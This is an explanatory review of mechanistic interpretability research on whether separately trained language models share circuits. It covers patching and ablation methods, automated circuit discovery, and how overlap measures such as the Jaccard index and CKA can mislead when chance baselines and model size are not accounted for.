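# Do different neural networks share the same circuits, and does the sharing level off as models grow?

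## What it means for two models to share a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by working out which parts produce a given behaviour, and how. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one such behaviour. Researchers have traced circuits in image classifiers, in small networks trained on arithmetic and in language models. They usually study one model at a time, which leaves open whether a circuit found in one model also appears in another trained separately. If circuits recur, work on a small, cheap model tells researchers something about the large models that people use. If they do not, researchers have to interpret every model afresh, task by task, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out.

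### The transformer as a graph

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. Between input and output, each position in the text carries a vector, a long list of numbers. It starts as an embedding that the model looks up for the token at that position, and each layer then adds to it:

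$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f_i^l$ is what its MLP block adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and adds a weighted mix of what it extracts from them. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time, passing its vector through two linear maps with a non-linear function between them. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

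Each component's input is a sum that includes the output of every earlier component, so we can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects two components when the output of one feeds the other. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

Circuits were studied in image classifiers before they were studied in language models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined image classifiers and used features as the nodes of a circuit. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge at a certain angle, or the fact that the word "dog" names an animal. It often corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the values the network computes on a particular input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead used whole attention heads, which are coarser units,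 and many later studies of language models work at the same level. In this sense, a circuit is a sparse subgraph of components and connections that suffices for most of the model's performance on one task, so identifying one requires measuring how much of the model's performance the subgraph preserves.

### Patching, ablation and faithfulness on one prompt

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

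To find the components behind this, an experimenter writes a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one only where the answer depends on it. Replacing the second "John" gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and now the right continuation is "John". Activation patching then takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

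1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference (still "Mary" minus "John").
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean one.

The effect of the patch is the share of the lost performance that it brings back:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

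A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. For example, if the clean prompt gives a logit difference of 3.5 and the corrupted prompt gives −3.5, a head scores 0.5 when patching it raises the logit difference in the corrupted run to 0.

An experimenter can also copy activations in the other direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls it "denoising" to paste clean activations into a corrupted run, and "noising" to paste corrupted activations into a clean one. Noising finds components that the behaviour needs, while denoising finds components that can restore it. A head with a working substitute elsewhere in the model may therefore look unimportant under noising and important under denoising. Path patching, a version for edges, changes only what one component passes to one other component.

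The choice of corruption also affects which heads are found. Zhang and Nanda compared the name swap above with a second method, which adds random noise to the embedding of the repeated name. On the same task in the same model, the two methods identified different sets of heads, and each missed heads that Wang and colleagues had found by more laborious means. So when two teams report different circuits in two models, the difference may come from their methods.

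Ablation removes a component's contribution to test what the model can still do without it. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never have received in training. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs. This disrupts the model less, but it can still produce a value that the component never outputs. For example, if the component's outputs lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre. Resampling ablation avoids this problem by substituting the component's output on another real input.

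Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation, taking averages over prompts with three unrelated names (for instance, "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to"). These prompts keep the original grammar but remove the information about which name repeats.

Researchers can judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's task performance remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads. Ablating the other heads lowered the logit difference by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. However, they ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running, so the 87% is the performance of the 26 heads and all the MLP blocks together.

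A circuit with a high faithfulness score may also have alternatives within the same model. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. High faithfulness shows that a set of heads is sufficient, so comparing such sets from two models means comparing two sufficient sets, each of which may not be the only one.

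### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis comes from *Zoom In*, which proposed, as the third of three "speculative claims" about neural networks, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues supported it with a few features from image models. In four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), they found curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to a curved edge in a particular orientation, and neurons that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine texture. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that better evidence would involve characterising several features closely, then showing that the same features form in many models, and finally showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

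The middle step is difficult because a comparison based on correlation could easily mistake two different features for one. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to much the same pictures.

In 2023 the hypothesis split in two. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its members (adding hours on a clock face is an example). They distinguished two claims:

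- Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways.
- Weak universality holds that common principles underlie the solutions, while each model implements them in features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary.

Their own networks fit the weak claim and contradict the strong one. All of them used the same algorithm, but the mathematical representations they fed into it varied with the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review*, restated the two claims as formal hypotheses and reported evidence for the weak form but not for the strong. They cite the same paper by Chughtai and colleagues for this, so their review is not independent evidence.

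The problem with weak universality is that it is rather easy to satisfy. Any two models that complete the IOI prompt correctly must in some sense find the name that occurs only once, so at that level of description they share a principle, whatever happens inside them. The claim is informative only if researchers specify how closely, and in what respect, the two circuits must match.

### The same in what respect?

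People who say that two models have "the same circuit" may mean that it sits in the same place in both, that it consists of the same kinds of components, that it runs the same algorithm, or that it appeared at the same point in training. These can come apart. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrowed an approach from neurophysiology, where brains differ in their details and researchers still classify cells by function, timing and wiring. He proposed five axes of correspondence between models:

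| Axis | Two models correspond when |
|---|---|
| Functional | both contain components that do the same job, wherever those components sit |
| Positional | the components sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Developmental | the components emerge after a similar amount of training |
| Relational | the components interact with others in the same way, for example by directly following heads that do some other job |
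| Configurational | the components occupy a similar region, or form a similar geometric pattern, in the space of weights or activations |

On Trott's account, two models share a circuit only if something in each performs the same function. Agreement on the other axes then strengthens the case that the two circuits are alike. Position is a much poorer guide than function. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so nothing in the standard architecture would make the first head of layer 3 do the same work in two training runs. Between a 12-layer model and a 48-layer one, only relative depth can be compared.

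"The same algorithm," which has no separate row in the table, is closest to function and relation combined, meaning the same jobs linked in the same order. Models that match in both can still differ somewhat, as the group-composition networks show.

Two models can develop the same kind of attention head at about the same point in training but in different layers. For example, when two copies of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, are trained from different seeds, both develop heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appear after roughly 1,000 training steps in both copies, but they may form in layer 3 of one and layer 4 of the other.

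Trott considers the objection that none of this will matter for long, because automated tools will soon find the circuits in any new model directly and nobody will need to extrapolate from an old one. He answers that a theory of what makes two models alike would still give researchers a vocabulary for describing similarities and differences among the many models those tools had mapped. That seems right, but it concedes that with good enough tools, researchers could understand large models whether or not they share circuits with other models.

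### Sharing between models and reuse within one

The phrase "across models and tasks" in *Zoom In* covers two things that need separate names. Cross-model sharing means that the same circuit appears in separately trained models. Within-model reuse means that one model uses the same components for different inputs, tasks or languages.

The IOI circuit includes heads that the same model also uses for another task. Among its 26 heads are induction heads, which earlier work had identified by their role in continuing repeated text. If "A B" has occurred and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the logit of "B". Wang and colleagues found that in the IOI circuit, these heads signal where the repeated name first appeared. We can't infer anything about other models from this reuse alone.

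Neither property implies the other. A model could run all its tasks through a small common set of heads unlike anything in other models. Two models could also have the same circuits while each uses a separate one for every task. Evidence for one property therefore doesn't establish the other, even though the literature calls both universality.

### Three questions about levelling off

Here, saturation means that a measure of sharing or reuse stops rising as models get larger. The claim that circuit sharing saturates can be an answer to at least three different questions.

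One can measure how similar the circuits for some task are in two separately trained models of the same size, then repeat with larger and larger pairs to see whether the similarity grows and eventually levels off. A plateau at a perfect match would be strong universality for large models, while a plateau well below it would mean that some differences remain however large the models become. The result may also depend on whether similarity is measured by function or by position, since circuits could keep converging in function long after their similarity in position had stopped increasing.

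Another sense of sharing concerns a single model at a time. In a model family, which is a set of models of several sizes built on one recipe, researchers can measure how far the circuits for different tasks or languages overlap inside each model. They can then check whether this overlap rises with size and levels off. This is easier to measure than sharing between models because it doesn't require comparing their components, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether two models share a circuit.

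The last concerns whether researchers keep finding new circuits as they study more models and tasks, or increasingly find ones they already know. Model size is not the main variable here. Olah and colleagues imagined that under the strongest form of universality, one could draw up a "periodic table" of visual features, which presupposes that the list is finite. The list can be finite even if no two models are alike. In the networks Chughtai and colleagues studied, mathematics fixes a finite list of representations for each group, and individual networks learn different selections from it. The number of distinct circuits also depends on what counts as the same circuit. If circuits must match in position, nearly every new model adds more to the list, but if they need only share an algorithm, a few entries may cover many models.

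## How the overlap between two circuits is measured

Researchers have to extract two circuits before they can compare them, and how they extract them limits what the comparison can show. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, through many rounds of patching on one model. That is too slow for dozens of models or training checkpoints, so most comparisons use automated methods, which take a model, a set of prompts and a stopping rule and return a list of edges.

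### Pruning edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold τ, and it works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph, with every edge intact.
2. At the node nearest the output, cut one incoming edge by replacing what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
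3. Measure how far the model's output probabilities now lie from those of the full model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.
4. If the cut raised the divergence by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then for the next node back, until no edge remains to test.

A higher threshold τ removes more edges, which makes the circuit smaller. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

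The algorithm was less dependable elsewhere. Conmy and colleagues report that its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and metric, and in one case on the order in which it tested the edges. It also tended to miss heads that lower the correct answer's logit, and it recovered none of them when they ran it on IOI with the logit difference as the metric.

### Scoring every edge from gradients

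ACDC needs roughly one run of the model per edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and larger models have more edges and take more compute per run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges at once. It uses the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations gives an estimate of how much a patch would change the loss.

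The prediction fails when the loss happens to be flat around the clean prompt, because the gradient there is close to zero even if the full change matters a great deal. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, gives the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score

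$$(a'_u - a_u)^\top \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the two prompts' embeddings, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is a loss, usually the task metric with its sign reversed. Five points ($m = 5$) proved to be enough. Extraction then goes as follows:

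1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the blends of the two prompts, and average the gradients at each component's input.
3. Compute the score of every edge.
4. Start the circuit from the logits alone. Of all the edges that lead into the circuit so far, add the one with the largest absolute score, and repeat until the circuit has $n$ edges.
5. Remove any component left without an incoming or outgoing edge, then ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness.

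Using absolute scores keeps components that push against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from plain EAP on six tasks, and much more faithful on some. For subject-verb agreement, plain EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, because it missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. But on IOI, scored by logit difference, EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 0.8.

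### Where the extraction stops

Once every edge has a score, researchers must choose how many to keep. Hanna and colleagues compared the smallest circuits they had found that reached 85% faithfulness. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for the smallest circuit that reached 80%, considering sizes from one edge to 5% of the model's edges. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead took a fixed percentage of the top-scoring components on each prompt, such as 10%, and kept those that appeared for at least half of the prompts.

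With a faithfulness target, circuit size varies. Tigges and colleagues found that it grew with model size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With a fixed percentage, circuit size is roughly constant, but a circuit may explain most of one model's behaviour and much less of another's. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) showed that measured faithfulness also depends on whether the test preserves all of a selected component's outgoing edges or only the selected edges.

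The scoring method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different attribution signal, on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A comparison between models therefore has to use the same extraction method for every model.

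### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index is the number of items that two sets have in common divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits of ten heads each have four heads in common, they share 4 of 16 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.25. Overlap can be measured over nodes or edges, and it is much lower for edges. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and found that even unrelated tasks had a node overlap of about 0.25 or more, while their edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

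The index treats every node or edge as equally important, whatever it does, and this can be very misleading. In the same study, the smallest plain-EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-traced IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. One task was to name the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" should give "gems"), and another was to name a capital's country. The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. A symmetric index can't represent this difference. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and cross-task faithfulness correlated strongly (0.86), so very high and very low overlaps are informative. Overlaps in the middle of the range are less informative,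 and most interesting comparisons fall there.

### What two random circuits would score

Suppose two circuits each contain a share $p$ of a model's nodes, chosen at random. A given node is in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

| Share of nodes in each circuit | Jaccard index expected by chance |
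|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.33 is therefore far above chance for circuits that take up 10% of a model and exactly at chance for circuits that take up half of it. Suppose two small models have circuits of 10% with an overlap of 0.30, and two large models have circuits of 50% with an overlap of 0.40. The raw index rises with size, but the overlap as a fraction of the distance from chance to a perfect score, $(J - J_{\text{chance}})/(1 - J_{\text{chance}})$, falls from 0.26 to 0.10.

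Two overlaps are comparable only if the circuits make up the same share of their models, or if each overlap is compared with the overlap expected by chance for circuits of their size. This matters for judging whether sharing levels off, because if a faithfulness target yields circuits whose share of the model changes with model size, raw Jaccard values will rise, fall or flatten for that reason alone.

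A difference in size between the two circuits also limits the index. If one circuit has 5% of the nodes and the other has 20%, the index can't exceed 0.25, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

For a significance test, Hanna and colleagues used the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If a model has $N$ nodes and the circuits have $K$ and $n$ of them, the probability of exactly $k$ in common by chance is

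$$\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

and summing this over all values from the observed overlap upwards gives the p-value.

Both calculations assume that every node is equally likely to enter a circuit, which is badly wrong for MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components, yet Li and Subramani found that they made up as much as 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks. Two 23-component circuits made up only of MLP blocks would have to share at least 20 of them, so their Jaccard index would be at least 0.77 whatever the tasks were, whereas the formula above gives 0.05. A fairer baseline draws random sets with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the real circuits, which is how Li and Subramani built the controls for their ablations.

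### One pair of models, several answers

Sheng and Fu's *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026) is the most detailed test of how much these choices matter. They trained transformers with 8 layers, 1,024 attention heads and about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Four of the nine tasks needed a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from a proof of each, and the other five combined rules. They varied names and irrelevant premises at random but kept the rules fixed, so differences between circuits could not come from a change in the task.

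Some of the models were dense, meaning any weight could take any value, and others had 25% to 90% of their weights held at zero during training. Sheng and Fu mainly compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights at zero, after both had gone through supervised training and then reinforcement learning. They ranked the heads in each circuit by how many of its connections ran through them, and compared the top ten. The average Jaccard index was 0.666 on problems that both models solved.

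This apparent overlap came mostly from how the program broke ties. It ranked heads by how many connections they had, and many heads had the same count. It took tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same head numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same circuits and counts, the index dropped to 0.028. A comparison with random sets would not have revealed the problem, because the original figure was significantly higher than one such baseline, which averaged 0.199 (p < 0.001).

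They also compared groups of connections, defined by layer, by the types of component at each end, and by whether those components also served the single-rule tasks. The overlap index for these groups was 0.163. Random sets drawn with equal probability scored 0.126 (p = 0.04), while random sets that favoured the groups with high scores in each model scored 0.155 (p = 0.32). Whether the two models overlap more than chance on this measure therefore depends on the baseline. The second baseline seems better, because a group that has many connections in any model will tend to appear in both lists. Even against that stricter baseline, the dense model overlapped more than chance with the models at other sparsity levels, for example 0.326 against 0.186 at 50%.

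Their data also show the effect of chance level. After supervised training only, the overlap between groups of connections in dense and 75%-sparse models was about 0.14 for 8-layer models and 0.41 for 4-layer ones. Random sets of matching size scored 0.14 and 0.39, so chance accounts for most of the nearly threefold difference.

Sheng and Fu then extracted circuits twice from the same model, which shows the highest overlap one can expect. The two extractions had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, so even a model compared with itself does not score 1. For the sparse model, random sets already scored 0.75 to 0.77. Circuit sizes were more stable than the circuits' membership. Three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning kept the same order by circuit size when the extraction was varied, though two circuits of equal size may share few components.

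A low score in this study is weak evidence that the models work differently. The study identifies heads by layer and number, so two separately trained models could run identical circuits and still score near zero. In one worked example, the dense and sparse models passed information along the same broad route through different components. The results also come from one synthetic task family and from transformers with only 4 or 8 layers, so they may not generalize. Sheng and Fu's list of what researchers should report applies more widely. It includes the extraction rule, threshold, treatment of ties, random baseline and level at which the circuits are compared.

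### Scoring what heads do

Node overlap between models of different shapes is undefined until someone matches their heads. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks and Qwen3 4B has 1,188, and there is no built-in way to tell which of Qwen's heads corresponds to the third head in Gemma's fifth layer.

Circuits can also be compared by measuring what their heads do, without matching individual heads. A common test for induction gives the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measures how strongly a head attends, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. Tigges and colleagues used similar scores for four types of head, including induction heads and the heads that copy the right name in IOI. They summed each score over all the heads in a circuit and tracked the total through training.

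Such totals work for models of any size, but they leave out how the heads connect and can only detect functions that researchers already know to look for. A larger circuit can also reach a higher total just by having more heads. Tigges and colleagues rescaled each total across training checkpoints, so their curves show when a function appears but are little help in comparing how much of it different models have.

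Heads with the same function can also have opposite effects on performance. Copy suppression heads lower the logit of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat. In GPT-2 small they hurt performance on IOI by lowering the logit of the correct name, while in the Pythia models they help by lowering the logit of the wrong one.

### Testing the steps of an algorithm

Path patching can test the connections between heads, which role scores don't measure. Suppose the proposed algorithm has one group of heads that detects the repeated name and passes the result to a second group, which copies the other name to the output. An experimenter first patches everything the detecting heads send out, and then only what they send to the copying heads. If the logit difference falls by 2.0 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second, the ratio is 0.75, and most of the detecting heads' effect goes through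 the copying heads, as proposed. Repeating this for each step gives a set of ratios that researchers can compare between a small model and a large one.

This measure comes closest to testing whether two models run the same algorithm, but it requires a hypothesis about the algorithm, and someone has to assign heads to groups in every model before measuring anything. Two models could also both have a ratio of 0.75 and differ completely in the remaining quarter. Because backup heads can take over when others lose their input, the effects of separate routes may not add up to the total.

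### Matching heads by their attention patterns

Researchers can pair individual heads by comparing where they attend. On a text of $T$ tokens, a head's attention weights form a $T \times T$ table, whatever the model's width or number of layers. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* uses these tables to compare heads across models trained from different random seeds, because the rows and columns correspond to the same tokens in every model.

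The method in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) also works for models of different sizes if they split text into the same tokens. Models from different families often split text differently, so their attention tables have different rows and columns.

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two tables. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the product of the tables' lengths as vectors, which gives 1 for tables that are identical up to scale. Since attention weights are never negative, the score can't fall below 0, and unrelated heads often score well above it, for instance when both put most of their weight on the first token. Attention patterns also don't show what a head does with the information from the tokens it attends to. A head that copies a name and a head that suppresses it may attend to the same word and have nearly the same pattern.

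The usual procedure is to take each head in one model, find the most similar head in the other model, and average these best similarity scores. Searching among more candidates raises the best score by chance. Suppose that no head has a true counterpart in the other model, and that similarities between unrelated heads follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 10 candidates will still score about 0.45 on average, the best of 100 about 0.55, and the best of 1,000 about 0.62.

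Larger models have more heads, so a best-match score will tend to rise with model size even if the models share nothing. The rise will also slow, since each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before. A plot of the score against model size therefore looks very much like sharing that grows and then levels off. To rule out this effect, researchers can search the same number of candidates at every size, or run the same search on heads that can't correspond, such as those of an untrained model with the same shape. Requiring one-to-one pairs stops a single nondescript head from being matched to dozens of others, but the search still tends to select pairs that score well by chance.

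### Comparing activations and features

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching components by comparing whole layers. Both models read the same $n$ inputs, and the experimenter records a layer's activations in each as a table, $X$ or $Y$, with one row per input and one column per dimension. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

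where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. In effect, CKA checks whether pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. The result runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one model's activations are rotated, so the two layers may differ in width and arrange their information differently.

CKA also has a chance level that depends on size. For random, unrelated activations of width $d$ in both models, measured on $n$ inputs, the expected value is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. The bias is smaller in practice because activations in trained models vary mostly along fewer directions than their width, and corrected versions of CKA largely remove it. Even then, a high CKA is evidence about representations and isn't direct evidence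 of shared circuits, because different components can compute similar information in the two models, and some of that information may play no role in the task.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a finer comparison. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers train one SAE on each model, run both models on the same text, and pair the features whose activations rise and fall together. They can then report the average correlation of the pairs, or the share of features that have a close match. The models can differ in width and depth, but if they split the text into different tokens, researchers again have to align the tokens first.

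Best-match bias is especially severe here, because a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features or more, and bigger models often get bigger dictionaries. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds can also learn partly different features, so the match between two models needs to be compared with the match between two SAEs for one model. Comparing models through SAEs also misses anything the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Even a close match between features meets only part of the standard Olah and colleagues set in *Zoom In*, because it doesn't test whether the same weights connect those features in both models.

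## Different circuits for one computation in the same model

Sheng and Fu extracted circuits repeatedly and found that two circuits from the same model can differ, but they showed this only in small models trained on proofs. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this variation much more fully in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Extracting the same circuit again

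The main task was copying. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more words as a distraction, and then the first five words again, so the correct continuation was the target. The corrupted prompt replaced the repeated five words with random ones. Because the meaning of the words is irrelevant, the experimenters could change the words without changing the task.

They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in Pythia's training data and matched the bands for word length. They also added a control condition that sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each of the five conditions, they drew three fresh sets of words and ran ACDC, the edge-pruning algorithm, on each set. Across five models, this gave 75 circuits. They set each model's pruning threshold once, using the control condition, so a difference between bands can't come from the threshold.

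| Model | Share of edges in the circuit | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The same-band column gives the noise level. In the 1.4B model, two circuits for the same task, extracted by the same method from the same kind of words, had an edge overlap of only 0.385. Chance explains very little of the drop from 0.795 to 0.385, because rescaling both figures by the overlap expected from random edges gives 0.75 and 0.38. An overlap of 0.37 between two training checkpoints of the 1.4B model, measured with this method, would therefore be no evidence that the circuit had changed.

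Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. The gap was only 0.013 to 0.032 but was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also somewhat bigger. Someone looking only at edges might well conclude that the models process rare and common words with different circuits.

### Whether the differences affect performance

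To test that conclusion, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the prompts of every other condition. A circuit specialised for rare words should do much worse on common ones. In the models above 70M, circuits had an average accuracy of 88% to 96% on their own band and 86% to 95% on the others, a loss of two or three percentage points. Circuits showed no measurable loss when run on a different draw from the same band.

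The averages include one larger failure in the 1.4B model, where circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

They attribute the remaining loss of two or three points to the ablation method, because the loss disappears when they set the ablated activations to zero instead of resampling them. I don't think that follows for the larger models, because zero ablation reduces the accuracy of the three largest models' circuits to under 1%, which leaves hardly anything to compare. Under mean ablation, the own-band advantage in the 410M and 1B models was about seven points, larger than under resampling but not statistically significant. A small amount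 of real specialisation is still possible.

Another test, the interchange intervention, doesn't depend on the extracted circuits. The experimenters ran the full model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the last position with that from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. Models with 160M parameters or more did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

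This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reported figures are for the layer where the intervention worked best, which was the last layer in the 70M, 160M and 410M models. Only a fixed readout follows that layer, so the patched model was bound to give the second prompt's answer about as often as the unpatched model does. In the 1B and 1.4B models, two more layers ran after the patched one. The result shows that these models store a finished answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it reveals little about how they compute that answer.

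Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether these methods would detect two mechanisms if they existed. They trained ten four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads impaired only the copying and removing MLP blocks impaired only the answers from the table, which confirmed that these models used different components for the two rules.

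The usual extraction and transfer tests separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The transfer test therefore doesn't always find agreement. But a split between attention and MLP blocks is about as clear as a separation can be, and two overlapping mechanisms in a large model would be harder to detect.

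Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the core tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" for a subject followed by a distracting noun of the opposite number. The resulting 75 circuits again differed in their edges and transferred well between bands. Circuits had a small but significant advantage on their own band only in the 410M model. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. This fits the view that circuit size caused the failure in the copying task.

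### A strict core and a majority core

If circuits with different edges do the same job, perhaps they share a smaller core that does the work. The answer depends on how one defines the core:

- The strict core contains only the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions.
- The majority core contains the edges that appear in at least three of the five.

On average, the strict core kept 71.4% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 70M model, and this share fell steadily with model size to 13.7% in the 1.4B model. The majority core did about as well as the full circuit in every model of 160M and above. The paper's figure of "at least 99%" is the share of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit that the majority core closes. In the 1.4B model, for example, the strict core had an accuracy of 12.4% and the full circuit 87.9%, and the edges found in three or four conditions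 made up the whole difference. The majority core differs between bands, and in the 1.4B model the versions for different bands had an average overlap of 0.656.

The two results are compatible because a strict intersection is very sensitive to noise. Suppose each extraction independently keeps a certain edge with probability 0.8. The edge then has a 94% chance of appearing in at least three of five circuits, but only a 33% chance of appearing in all five. If the intersection loses the only remaining link between two steps of the computation, it can no longer do the copying.

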